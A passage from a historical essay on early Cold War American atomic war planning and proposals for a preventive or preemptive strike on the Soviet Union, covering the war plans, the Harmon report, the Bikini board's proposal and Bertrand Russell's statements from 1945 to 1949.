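The B-29 did not have the range to attack the Soviet Union from the United States and return, so it needed airfields in places such as Britain, Egypt and Okinawa. In 1948 the area around Cairo and Suez had only one suitable runway over 7,000 feet, and British runways of 6,000 feet were too short for a B-29. Many of the cargo planes that would have moved the bombs were busy supplying Berlin. According to Holloway, the B-29s that Truman sent to Europe that summer could not carry atomic bombs.

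By April 1950 the command was much better prepared. One of LeMay's generals told a conference of Air Force commanders that the command had 512 bombers, half of which could carry atomic bombs. It also had about 80 picked crews, each studying its own aiming point in the Soviet Union. The plan was to move most of the force to eight airfields in Britain and launch the first strike on the sixth day.

Three of those airfields still had runways that were too short, and defenses were so sparse that LeMay warned he might lose his entire striking force. The B-36, a newer bomber with a much longer range, could use bases in Alaska, but it might not start again after landing there in midwinter. No American fighter could escort the bombers to their targets.

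The crews also had to find their targets. By 1947 the Air Force had listed more than 5,000 possible targets, about 4,000 of them industrial sites in the Soviet Union, but it could not locate many of them. Much of its information came from Project Wringer, which interviewed former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviet Union. Much of what they knew was out of date. In April 1950 the command had usable target material for 60 of the 123 areas it planned to attack. It expected to photograph the others after the war began, but it had about a quarter of the reconnaissance aircraft the job required.

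LeMay's crews practiced by making radar runs on American cities. In January 1949 they missed by an average of about 5,000 feet on their first approach, roughly the radius within which the bomb would destroy its target. They would have hit the intended city but often missed a specific factory within it. A year later the average miss had fallen to about 2,500 feet, but the crews faced no enemy fire during these exercises.

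### The war plans

The plans share an outline in which the Soviet army advances, Western forces fall back, American bombers attack Soviet industry from bases around the edge of the continent, and Western armies return later if necessary.

| Plan | Atomic attack | Western Europe | How the war ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincher, 1946 | No detailed targets at first; an Air Force supplement named 17 oil-producing cities | Mostly lost, with a possible stand in Italy or Spain | Invasion of the Soviet Union, unless bombing makes it unnecessary |
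| Broiler, 1947 | 34 bombs on 24 cities | Lost at first | Repeated attacks on Soviet industry |
| Halfmoon, 1948 | About 70 bombs in the opening phase | Retreat to the Rhine, then evacuation by sea | A land invasion at no set date |
| Trojan, early 1949 | 133 bombs on 70 cities | Lost within about two months | An offensive in western Eurasia after the bombing |
| Offtackle, December 1949 | 220 bombs on 104 cities | Lost, while the Allies hold Britain and North Africa | A return to the continent and campaigns like those of 1944–45 |

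Broiler's planners assumed that they would have at least 100 bombs, about twice the number that existed in June 1948. They knew that some B-29 crews would have to fly one-way missions. Gentile writes that the planners aimed at industry but regarded the suffering of civilians as a bonus. A 1948 plan called Crankshaft raised the possibility of attacking the Soviet people directly to break their will, but its planners drew back because they did not know whether killing civilians would have that effect.

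Battle's figure of about 70 bombs for Halfmoon is also more than the United States had in mid-1948, so the plan must have relied on bombs not yet built. Battle gives 147 bombs for Trojan, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 133. The planners kept some bombs in reserve for Soviet atomic installations, which may explain the difference.

Offtackle was closer to what the country could do, but still well beyond it. In early 1950 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon body that Forrestal had set up to settle disputes of this kind, found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the roughly 6,000 flights the plan required. It expected Soviet defenses to destroy half the bombers in a daylight attack and a third at night.

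Holloway finds that military planners on both sides in these years did not think the atomic bomb would win a world war by itself. Some airmen, however, thought that bombing could win such a war within days, and the Air Force suggested in 1947 that it could "kill a nation" by hitting a few key points.

### The Soviet army and Western Europe

Pincher listed 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Moscow's allies, against 17 Western ones. Battle gives 175 Soviet and 75 Eastern European divisions for 1948, against fewer than 20. Many Soviet divisions were well under strength, so these counts exaggerate the gap, but American planners still did not believe they could stop a Soviet advance. Condit (1996), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*, blames tight budgets for a strategy that "conceded the initial loss" of Western Europe and eastern Asia.

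The timing was as unfavorable to the United States as the numbers. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) reproduces an intelligence estimate that the Soviet army could reach the Rhine in five to ten days, the Seine by day 25, and the Pyrenees and the Atlantic coast by day 50 or 60. Under Trojan, the first atomic strike would come on day nine, and American bombers would not finish bombing the 70 cities until about day 30, when Soviet troops could already have been past Paris.

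That estimate left out the effects of atomic bombing because the intelligence officers did not know what attacks were planned. Bombing would have slowed a long campaign by cutting off fuel and spare parts. But an army can fight for weeks on supplies it already has, and American bombs would have fallen mainly on the factories and refineries that produced new supplies.

Soviet planners seem to have expected much the same war. Holloway, working from fragmentary evidence, finds that in 1950 they thought an American atomic offensive would fail to defeat them, while their own armies would push the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. An American president who struck first would therefore have risked losing the countries he most wanted to protect.

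### Who was to start the war

Broiler and Trojan were plans for responding to a Soviet attack, although some writers describe them as plans for an American surprise attack. Broiler assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first. Trojan was for use if Soviet aggression had "forced" war on the United States, a word Harmon and colleagues quote from the plan. Pincher and Halfmoon also began with Soviet invasions, Pincher with one of the Middle East and Western Europe and Halfmoon with one of Western Europe.

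The plans had the United States use atomic bombs first, but not start the war. Trojan also aimed to exploit "surprise and shock," but surprise there meant hitting many cities before Soviet air defenses had adapted, in a war that had already begun.

Gentile is right that these plans shared with preventive war the important idea of destroying the enemy's ability to fight before he could use it. An American government that had decided on preventive war could have started with the same target list. But a target list does not show which side the planners expected to attack first, which they stated explicitly in the plans.

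A preventive attack would have given Strategic Air Command some advantages that the war plans did not assume. The United States could have chosen the date, moved its bombers and assembly teams in advance, and struck on the first day of the war instead of the ninth. Soviet air defenses might not have been on alert. But moving the force would have taken days and involved hundreds of aircraft, so Moscow might have noticed. The move also depended on Britain and other governments letting the United States use their airfields to start a war. Surprise would not have given the United States more bombs. At best, a surprise attack during the monopoly would have delivered every bomb to its target, and the committee that reported in May 1949 on an attack on seventy Soviet cities estimated the effects of that outcome.

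### The Harmon report

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort, and especially to the Soviet will to fight. The Chiefs gave the question to a committee of two officers each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee reported on 12 May 1949, less than four months before the Soviet test.

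The Harmon committee examined the opening phase of Trojan, in which American bombers would attack 30 cities within two weeks and 40 more by about the thirtieth day, using up most of the stockpile. It was instructed to assume that all the bombs would reach their target areas. It also assumed that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, though LeMay's crews were not yet that accurate at the start of 1949. The censor removed the 3,000-foot figure from one published copy of the committee's report, but another copy includes it.

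On these assumptions, the committee estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The Soviet Union could repair the damage unless further attacks prevented it. The committee reached its estimate both by studying seven industries separately and by calculating how much of the total area of Soviet cities the bombs would damage, assuming that industry is mostly where people live. It admitted that some of its percentages were more precise than the evidence justified.

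The attack would probably severely damage three-quarters of oil refining and all production of high-octane aviation fuel. It would cut steelmaking by about 45 percent and put more than half of aircraft assembly out of action. But it would hardly affect electric power, and unskilled workers could quickly repair most of the damage to railroads.

Up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people living in the 70 cities would die, and another 4 million would be injured. The toll would depend partly on how well the Soviet government sheltered its people, and the committee saw little sign of shelters for the urban population. The Soviet Union had lost many more people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting.

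The committee did not think the bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender, "destroy the roots of Communism" or seriously weaken the leadership's control. It expected most Soviet citizens to take the bombing as proof that their government had been telling the truth about foreigners, and to become more united and more willing to fight. A minority might turn against the regime, but they would matter little unless conditions became far more favorable to them. The committee thought the attack would cause a psychological crisis that the Allies could exploit if their armies moved quickly, but under Trojan those armies would have been retreating.

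American bombing would leave the Soviet army with most of its ability to advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages would weaken it later. The bombing would also invite Soviet retaliation with whatever weapons of mass destruction Moscow had.

The committee reported that it did not know enough about Soviet atomic installations to assign bombs to them, and it had no evidence that the attack on the 70 cities would destroy much of the atomic program. The Soviet bomb project could therefore have survived largely intact even if every bomb reached its target. This finding was especially damaging to the case for preventive war, because it meant that bombing alone had a low chance of ending the danger for good (*s* in the earlier calculation).

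The committee nevertheless thought the bomb was the only way to do serious damage quickly. It called the advantages of using it early "transcending" and wanted the United States to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the committee's conclusions, but described its findings on morale as informed opinion on a question that nobody could answer firmly. That was fair, since no one had ever bombed a country in this way. The findings about oil, steel and the advance of the Soviet army depended less on guessing how people would react.

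The committee also based its estimates on every bomb reaching its target. According to its table, if only half did, both the deaths and the area of damage would be halved, with about 1.5 million people killed.

Writers sometimes confuse the Harmon report with Offtackle. The figures of 70 cities, 30 to 40 percent of industry and 2.7 million dead come from Harmon's study of Trojan. The figures of 220 bombs, 104 cities and bomber losses of a third to a half come from Offtackle, which the Joint Chiefs approved seven months later. Offtackle's planners adopted Harmon's conclusion that such an attack would not be enough to win.

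### How the answer changed by 1953

In 1948 the United States could have destroyed parts of perhaps two dozen Soviet cities, after a delay, if its crews could find them. It would then have faced a long war in Europe with most of its bombs gone. By the spring of 1950, LeMay thought the position had changed. He told the Air Force commanders that if war came that year or the next, his command could probably do its job and guarantee "ultimate victory" with acceptable losses. It could now drop about 70 bombs on the sixth day of a war, up from about 20 on the ninth day a year earlier.

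LeMay was more confident than the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had been in its verdict on Offtackle two months earlier. He may have been right about ultimate victory, which could still have come only after a long war. But he expected the American advantage to be brief, citing an estimate that by mid-1952 the Soviet Union would be able to deliver between 45 and 90 bombs on targets in the United States.

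The large American buildup came after the Korean War began. According to Moody's *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995), a lack of money had been the main obstacle, and the war removed it. Bombs became smaller and more numerous. By early 1952 the NATO commander in Europe had 80 atomic weapons available, some of which fighters could deliver, so the United States could finally plan to use them against an advancing army. The largest of the new bombs was about ten times as powerful as the Mark 3. Under a 1953 war plan, the United States could therefore threaten both Soviet cities and the armies that bombers under the Trojan plan would have left to advance.

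After the Soviet test, American planners gave first priority to destroying the forces that could deliver Soviet atomic bombs, which were much harder to find than cities. LeMay said in 1950 that there was too little intelligence on these forces even to estimate what his bombers could do against them. Better photographs might not have solved the problem, because Soviet bombers, unlike cities, might have moved by the time the photographs were ready.

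In 1953 a subcommittee of the National Security Council studied how much direct harm the Soviet Union could do to the United States up to July 1955. According to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, its terms included attacks on the overseas bases that American bombers would need at the start of a war. The best time militarily for an American first strike was probably around 1950 to 1952, after the monopoly had ended, when the American force was growing quickly and the Soviet one was still small. Even then the Soviet army could have marched into Western Europe, and nobody in Washington could have promised the president that a strike would destroy every Soviet bomb on the ground.

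## First-strike proposals inside the government, 1945–1949

American officials began writing about striking first within weeks of Japan's surrender, years before the United States could have done it effectively. Much of what they wrote was contingency planning for what to do, including striking first, if an attack appeared to be coming. Advocates of preventive war went further and recommended starting the war. Some of the best-known documents contain both planning and advocacy, and historians have sometimes counted the planning as advocacy.

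### The Joint Chiefs' papers on the first blow

In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved JCS 1496, a statement of postwar military policy drafted by their planners. It held that if a potential enemy was clearly gathering its forces for aggression, the United States must not let that enemy hit first merely to avoid looking aggressive. It called for the government to press for a quick political decision and meanwhile prepare to "strike the first blow if necessary."

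This was contingency planning. The planners assumed an enemy already preparing for war and left the decision to the government. They did not specify how close the enemy's attack had to be, so their wording covered preemption and perhaps some preventive attacks, but they did not recommend war with anyone. According to Keiichi Hatakeyama, a Japanese scholar of American postwar planning, the military did not yet expect an armed confrontation with the Soviet Union. It worried more about Soviet political and economic influence, and it had not worked out how the atomic bomb would change strategy. The Chiefs sent the paper to the State Department, where it became another statement of general principles.

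In October the Chiefs approved a report on the bomb. Gentile quotes its proposal to use the weapon against industrial areas and cities to make an enemy yield through "terror and disintegration of national morale." This was advice on how to fight a war, whoever started it. Arai (2008), in *U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, finds that the Chiefs were discussing both first strikes and deterrence before the summer of 1947, so both ideas predate the Soviet bomb.

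The Chiefs returned to the subject in a February 1947 memorandum on preparing industry for war. They feared that a Soviet surprise attack would leave no time to convert factories. If warning was short, they wrote, the country had to recognize early that war was "practically at hand," because entering it early would bring important military advantages and might be essential to keep the Soviet Union from dominating the world. The Chiefs were describing preemption at most, since a war that is practically at hand is one that the other side is about to start or has already started against someone else. Gentile, however, treats the passage as part of a shift toward preventive war.

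### Groves and the waning lead

In a memorandum of 2 January 1946, Leslie Groves considered how atomic weapons would affect the future army. He wrote that a truly realistic United States would let only firm allies it trusted completely make or possess atomic weapons. If any other country started to make them, he wrote, the United States would destroy that country's capacity to do so before it became a threat.

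Groves said that a realistic country would attack another country's atomic weapons program, even one that might be years from producing a bomb. This is preventive war in its plainest form, but he stopped just short of recommending it. He implied that the United States was not realistic in this sense, and he accepted an enforceable international ban as an alternative. He also expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to build a bomb, so he was not asking for an attack in 1946.

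Groves's memorandum reached the State Department, which later printed it as the first document in *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. It did not become policy. Five days after Groves wrote it, Secretary of State James Byrnes put him on a committee to prepare an American plan for international control.

The Joint Chiefs' planners consulted Groves that winter and drew a different conclusion from the same worry. In *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, they warned that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time" and called for all possible action, meaning negotiation, before other countries had the bomb. With its crowded cities and concentrated industry, the United States had more to lose from atomic war than most countries, and it would never again have as much influence over the terms of an agreement.

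The planners saw no realistic inspection system that could guarantee against secret bombs, and they doubted that any great power would trust foreign inspectors. The only complete solution they could think of was a world state, which they considered out of reach. They still thought the government had to seek international control of atomic weapons, because the alternative was an arms race. They did not discuss destroying foreign plants as a third possibility, although the man they had consulted had just raised it.

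### What the Bikini board proposed

The fullest official case for striking first came from the Bikini board, which the Joint Chiefs had set up to study damage to ships. In July 1946, during Operation Crossroads, the United States exploded two atomic bombs among 88 target ships at Bikini Atoll. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the evaluation board. The other civilians were Bradley Dewey, who ran a chemical company, and Thomas Farrell, who had been Groves's deputy. The board also included four officers, among them Admiral Ofstie and General Wedemeyer.

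Their instructions were to pay particular attention to strategy, which they interpreted broadly. Their reasoning, preserved in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947), began with the lack of any defense. Fighters and radar might help if warning came early enough, but the country was too large to protect everywhere. Engineers could put a small military installation underground, but not a whole city.

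The second Bikini test had made this worse, because the bomb exploded underwater and threw up a radioactive mist that nobody had predicted. The board imagined the same explosion in the harbor of a modern city, with survivors unable to tell whether they had received a fatal dose and refugees carrying contamination out on their clothes. It suspected that people who knew more about the bomb would panic more readily, and judged Americans much more vulnerable than people in some other nations.

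The board next considered the advantage of surprise. An aggressor who struck suddenly with a number of bombs might ensure the defeat of an initially stronger country. Retaliating afterward could be little comfort, or impossible. The board concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defense, and that the United States had to be ready to use them before an enemy could do it significant damage.

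As the board understood American practice, the president could use force without a declaration of war only after an enemy had taken American lives or property. The board therefore wanted a law requiring the president to strike first at an enemy preparing an atomic attack, a proposal Forrestal later summarized for the White House. The law's new definitions of aggression and "incipient attack" would include "the readying of atomic weapons against us." Congress would revise the definitions from time to time and draft standing orders for the president to follow.

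The board insisted that only Congress could make war and that it could never delegate this power. It therefore proposed that Congress define in advance what would count as an attack, leaving the president to judge whether the facts fitted. This answer is strained, because a declaration of war names an enemy and responds to events that Congress knows about, whereas a standing order would commit the country to war in circumstances that Congress could only imagine. The board also left Congress to decide whether to publish the definitions or keep them secret. Secret definitions would have deterred nobody, and American voters would not have known what their government had promised to go to war over.

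### Preemption or preventive war

Whether the board was proposing preemption or preventive war depends on which of its triggers one reads.

| What the other country is doing | Where it appears | Kind of strike |
|---|---|---|
| Readying an atomic attack on the United States | Conclusions and policy chapter | Preemption |
| Readying atomic weapons "against us" | Proposed law | Preemption, unless "readying" includes building them |
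| Processing and stockpiling fissionable material | Policy chapter | Preventive attack |

The board wrote that one country might process and store fissionable material without committing an aggressive act, while the same behavior by another country at another time might "call for swift action in the national defense." A country needs fissionable material before it can build a bomb, so this standard would have allowed an attack on a country that did not yet have one. This is close to Groves's idea, with Congress deciding which countries to trust.

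Most of the report concerns preemption. The board repeatedly described an enemy preparing to attack, and its draft press release described a president acting when he and his Cabinet believed that another nation was "preparing an atomic attack upon the United States." Compton consistently called the American response a counterattack. The board did not recommend going to war with the Soviet Union in 1947, and its chapter on atomic policy named no enemy. The proposal is best described as a plan for preemption with a clause that would have permitted preventive war.

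That clause mattered because the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to ready until August 1949, so the only trigger that could apply to it was the stockpiling of fissionable material. Detecting this would have required good information about Soviet plants, which American analysts were then badly underestimating. The board knew how much its scheme depended on intelligence, and called for an intelligence service far more effective than any the country had ever had.

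RAND uses "anticipatory attack" as a general term for strikes ranging from preemptive to preventive, and the board's proposal covers much of that range. Under international law, a truly preemptive strike generally counts as self-defense, but a preventive one usually does not. Congress could have changed the definition of aggression in American law, but other countries would not have had to accept it.

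Gentile reads the report as an argument for preventive war, and Ofstie's views support that reading. Ofstie wrote his secret memorandum less than a year after the board finished its work, and he talked of knocking "hell out of Moscow." But the report was unanimous, and Ofstie's private opinions are weak evidence of how the other six signers understood it.

The word "retaliation" in Secretary of Defense Forrestal's covering letter came from the board, whose recommendation he was repeating. Gentile also makes too much of the word by reading it as Forrestal's hedge. If anyone was hedging, it was the board, which used "retaliation" for an attack meant to land before the enemy's.

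### Who read it and what became of it

Gentile dates the report to December 1947, but that is the date of the Joint Chiefs' paper on releasing it. The board held its last meeting on 24 June. Parsons (1947), in *Final Report of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Evaluation Board*, recorded on 30 July that a copy had gone to Truman's naval aide on the orders of the secretary of the navy, then Forrestal. It is unclear whether Truman read it that summer.

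The Atomic Energy Commission checked the Evaluation Board's report for secrets. In the Division of Military Application's *Final Report of the JCS Evaluation Board for Operation CROSSROADS* (1947), the commission's reviewers asked for cuts on detecting distant explosions and on technical matters, but not to the proposal to let the president attack first.

The Joint Chiefs then reviewed a version that the board wanted to publish and found it suitable for release from a military point of view. But they bracketed the passages on aggression and incipient attack, which they called "basically of a political nature and thus beyond their purview," and asked that Truman consider those passages before he released anything.

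Gentile takes this to mean that the Chiefs wanted the president to think about reorienting national strategy, and he notes that they did nothing to discredit the idea. But they asked Truman to decide whether the public should read the passages. The brackets show that the Chiefs thought the subject was a matter for the president, but not whether they agreed with the board.

The board had written that if an enemy "prepares an attack," the United States should overwhelm him before he could do significant damage. In case Truman objected, Compton proposed changing the words to "attacks," which would have turned a first strike into ordinary retaliation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted this as a fallback. Compton also warned that Dewey intended to speak publicly about the need to reconsider when the country could order a counterattack. Both men had agreed to serve only after Forrestal assured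 them that they could comment freely on anything except military secrets.

The government did not release the report. Compton wrote in the Research and Development Board's *War Council Item on Bikini Report, BW, etc* (27 January 1949) that he wanted to avoid "a second embarrassing episode" in which someone again vetoed publication. He suggested that a small, unannounced committee prepare a new public statement. He still wanted to publish the recommendation on ordering a counterattack before an actual attack. Congress never passed the law the board had asked for.

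Some officers with no authority over atomic bombs argued in print for striking first. In 1947 Dale Smith proposed in the Air Force's professional journal that bombers fly one-way missions over the Soviet Union, writing that "the best defense is the first offense in force." A year later Colonel Matthew Deichelmann argued in the same journal that the public should be educated so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack. Gentile counts both as advocates of preventive war, though Deichelmann's condition is closer to preemption.

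### Who controlled the bombs

The president's personal control over atomic weapons dates from the last week of the war with Japan. The original strike order of July 1945 had let the military drop additional bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August Groves told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, in a memorandum that another would be available shortly. *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, from The President and the Bomb, includes Marshall's note on the memorandum that the bomb was "not to be released upon Japan without express authority from the President." That day Truman told his Cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

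Congress added a second barrier by giving civilians custody of the weapons. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, Groves opposed this provision of the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act, along with its weak security rules and the small role it gave the military. The Senate passed the bill anyway on 1 June 1946. Once the Atomic Energy Commission took over, it held the bombs that the armed services' bombers would carry.

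The services soon tried to get the bombs back. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, date the start of the custody dispute to the summer of 1947, when the Bikini board finished its report. The board recommended considering whether the services should own and control the bombs once the Commission had made them. Military custody would have suited a policy of preemption, since a force that might have only hours to act could not easily spend them collecting its weapons from another agency. Compton personally thought this was a bad time to unsettle the Commission, although by January 1949 he wanted to publish the board's recommendation on custody too.

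The dispute peaked in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, when Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the bombs to the military. The services argued that the people who would have to use the weapons needed to be familiar with them and have them at hand. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, Truman replied that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, and that the country had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands until April 1951, during the Korean War, when he let the Air Force have the nuclear cores of nine of them.

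Civilian custody made it almost impossible for officers such as Ofstie to act on their views by starting an atomic war on their own. It also slowed preemption, though in 1948 the days needed to assemble each bomb were a bigger delay. It was a much weaker obstacle to preventive war, because if Truman had wanted one, he could have chosen the date and ordered the Commission to hand over the bombs beforehand.

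### The National Security Council papers of 1948

The services also wanted to know whether they could count on using the bomb. In May 1948 Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked for a ruling from the National Security Council, created the year before to coordinate foreign and military policy. The council responded that September with NSC 30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, which required the military to be ready to use atomic weapons "promptly and effectively" if hostilities broke out and left the decision to use them to the president. It advised against deciding in advance whether, or under what circumstances, to use them.

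The council gave several reasons for not making a decision. Nobody could foresee the conditions of a future war. A public debate would confront Americans with a moral question before they understood what was at stake. It might also lead Moscow to suspect that the United States would hold back, and so provoke the aggression that American policy was meant to prevent. Western Europeans, who relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army, would feel abandoned. The planners could work without a decision, because they would go on preparing to use every weapon the country had.

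NSC 30 thus went against the central idea of the Bikini report. The board wanted Congress to define beforehand when the president had to strike, while the council wanted no such definition. But NSC 30 discussed using the bomb "in the event of war" without addressing who might start one, so it did not forbid a president from striking first.

The paper also weakens Gentile's claim that officials later projected deterrence back onto these years. The council was reasoning in terms of deterrence in 1948 when it described the bomb as the main counterweight to Soviet military power in Europe and worried that doubts about American willingness to use it would invite an attack. The Bikini board had also listed deterring an enemy as the first purpose of a superior atomic force.

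The council came closer to ruling out preventive war in NSC 20/4, a statement of American aims toward the Soviet Union that Truman approved in November 1948. The statement grew out of work by Kennan's Policy Planning Staff. The United States would use "methods short of war" to try to reduce Soviet power and influence until they no longer threatened other countries, and to change how Moscow behaved abroad. Those methods included keeping enough military strength to deter an attack, helping friendly countries and encouraging discontent inside the Soviet bloc.

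NSC 20/4 set out what the United States should seek if war came, including an end to Soviet domination beyond Russia's borders, without insisting in advance on unconditional surrender. These ambitious aims were part of contingency planning and not a recommendation to start a war. The National Security Council thought that Moscow was probably not planning a deliberate attack, though either side might blunder into a conflict. It expected the Soviet Union to be able to make serious atomic attacks on the United States by 1955 at the latest. Advocates of preventive war used such forecasts to argue for striking early, but the council wanted to use the intervening years to build up American and allied strength.

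## Proposals outside the government for an ultimatum or a strike

While the National Security Council was settling on "methods short of war," several well-known people outside the government wanted a confrontation with the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, most of them beginning with an ultimatum. The best-documented case is that of Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. Scholars still argue about what he proposed, partly because he later denied it.

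Russell wanted a world government that alone would hold the most powerful weapons. According to Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Russell thought nearly all wars were wrong but would support a few to save civilization, such as the war against Hitler. By 1945 he believed Stalin had taken Hitler's place. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he proposed inviting the Soviet Union and going ahead without it if it refused, while Russell wanted to make it join.

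Russell had a better idea than most people of how long the monopoly would last. He told the House of Lords in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably have a bomb "within a few years" (Lackey, 1984, *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*). Groves gave the Senate a much longer estimate that same month.

### Russell's statements, 1945–1949

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three positions that Russell might have held:

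1. **Unconditional war.** The West ought to attack the Soviet Union now or soon.
2. **A threat expected to work.** The West ought to attack unless the Soviet Union accepts international control, and it will probably accept.
3. **A threat expected to fail.** The West ought to attack unless the Soviet Union accepts, and it will probably refuse.

| Date | Statement | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1945 | Letter to Gamel Brenan | Unconditional war, which Russell described but declined to advocate |
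| 20 October 1945 | Article in *Cavalcade* | A threat, with no forecast of the Soviet answer |
| 3 December 1947 | Address to the Royal Empire Society | A threat expected to work |
| 6 March 1948 | Article in the *New Leader* | A threat, with "no opinion" on whether it would work |
| 5 May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | A threat expected to fail |
| 20 November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | Disputed |
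| 3 September 1949 | Article in the *New Leader* | A threat, with some hope that it would work |

Russell wrote to his close friend Brenan less than a month after Hiroshima. He told her that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and established a world empire with the atomic bomb. He called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating" and predicted that it would not happen. Blitz reads the letter as a gloomy remark to a friend, not a policy proposal.

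Seven weeks later Russell was advocating something close to it. On 9 October he sent an article called "What America Could Do with the Atomic Bomb" to Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, according to the Bertrand Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 56847*. The same day he sent an article of the same name to Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time* and *Life*, and told him that the British magazine *Cavalcade* was about to print it, according to the archives. *Cavalcade* presumably ran this piece on 20 October as "Humanity's Last Chance."

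In the article, Russell proposed a confederation of nations with control over armaments. If the Soviet Union still refused to join after time for "mature consideration," the conditions for a justifiable war would be met. Perkins finds four such conditions in the article: peaceful persuasion must have failed, the war must be winnable without exhausting the winners, the world government must be democratic, and the purpose must be to make future wars less likely. Russell added that "a casus belli" (an occasion for war) "would not be difficult to find," which implies that the war would not have to wait for a Soviet attack.

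Russell doubted that his plan would be adopted, because the United States would also have to give up sovereignty. As a second best, he suggested that the United States keep the bomb and protect any country that joined it and agreed not to build one. Perkins notes that this resembles the North Atlantic alliance, formed four years later.

According to the Bertrand Russell Archives, five widely circulated American periodicals rejected a 1946 article by Russell on preventing atomic war before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it.

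After Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, Russell wanted the West to enforce it. In his address of 3 December 1947 he imagined an alliance telling the Soviet Union, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." He was "inclined to think" that Moscow would give way. If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government, provided the West acted soon. In another speech around that time he called a Soviet retreat "highly probable."

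Russell was gloomier in private. Nine days before the address, he wrote to Einstein that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one," lay in frightening Russia. He may have meant that the West was unlikely to make the threat, not that Moscow was unlikely to yield. But Perkins's defense of Russell depends on Russell's public optimism, and the letter is a reason to doubt how firmly he held it.

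After Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in early 1948, Russell's public forecasts became gloomier. In *Horizon* that April he ranked the possible futures. He put a peaceful division of the world into two zones first and "a war soon, ending in an American victory," second, ahead of a Russian victory and a draw. He thought the peaceful division unlikely and expected a war.

### The letter to Marseille

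Russell made his harshest statement privately, in a reply to Walter Marseille, a Berkeley psychiatrist who had sent him a paper that proposed forcing inspection on the Soviet Union. Russell agreed with the paper. He wrote, in a letter transcribed by the Bertrand Russell Archives, that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong.

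Russell expected this war to devastate Western Europe. Military strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviet army from overrunning it as far as the Straits of Dover. He added that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach. He expected Soviet forces to destroy England's big towns even without atomic bombs, and to send nearly all of the continent's educated people to labor camps, where most would die. He thought America would win in the end, but Western Europe would be "lost to civilization for centuries." He wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

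The same letter contains an argument for delay. The strategists had also told Russell that the West would be stronger in a few years and that the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. He thought it would be "an immeasurable boon" if waiting made it possible to hold the existing lines in Germany and Italy. He was willing to accept a war that he expected to ruin Europe, but he was not asking for it that summer. The strategists were wrong about the Soviet bomb, which was less than sixteen months away.

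Blitz attributes the letter's tone to the Berlin blockade, which he says had begun weeks earlier. But the full blockade did not start until late June, so it can explain only part of the tone.

### The talk at Westminster School

The statement that caused Russell the most trouble came in answer to a question at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948. He had told the audience that the West should strengthen its alliance as fast as it could and hope the Russians would see that they could not win a war. Someone then asked what Britain's chances of survival would be in another war.

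According to the published record, Russell said there were three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in." The West could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and win fairly swiftly, fight afterwards and win after frightful carnage, or submit. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him.

The next day the *Observer* ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb." Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became chancellor of the exchequer, recalled decades later that Russell had called for a nuclear attack on humanitarian grounds. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, objected that Lawson had left out the condition about Soviet policy. Lawson answered that Russell had expected the condition to be met.

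Blitz sides with Griffin and notes that Russell had the words about Soviet policy italicized before the talk was printed. But the talk came out in January 1949, so Russell had probably seen the headlines before he made the correction. Perkins reads the answer as a comparison between two wars, not as a recommendation to start one. That fits the question Russell was asked, but listeners understandably heard a recommendation, since Stalin only had to continue his existing policy to meet the condition.

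Russell's answer to another question that day is harder to defend. Asked how he knew the war would be short, he replied, according to Lackey, that "some people who knew" had told him atomic bombs would end the Russian war effort very quickly. Six months earlier he had told Marseille that the best experts expected the Soviet army to reach the Channel. The two claims could both be true if the bombing worked after Europe had fallen, but he didn't tell the audience that Europe might fall first.

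Russell repeated the threat on 3 September 1949, writing in the *New Leader* that the West should insist on international control "even to the point of war, if necessary," because the Russians might soon have the bomb. He could not have known that they had already tested one.

### Whether a threat is different from advocating war

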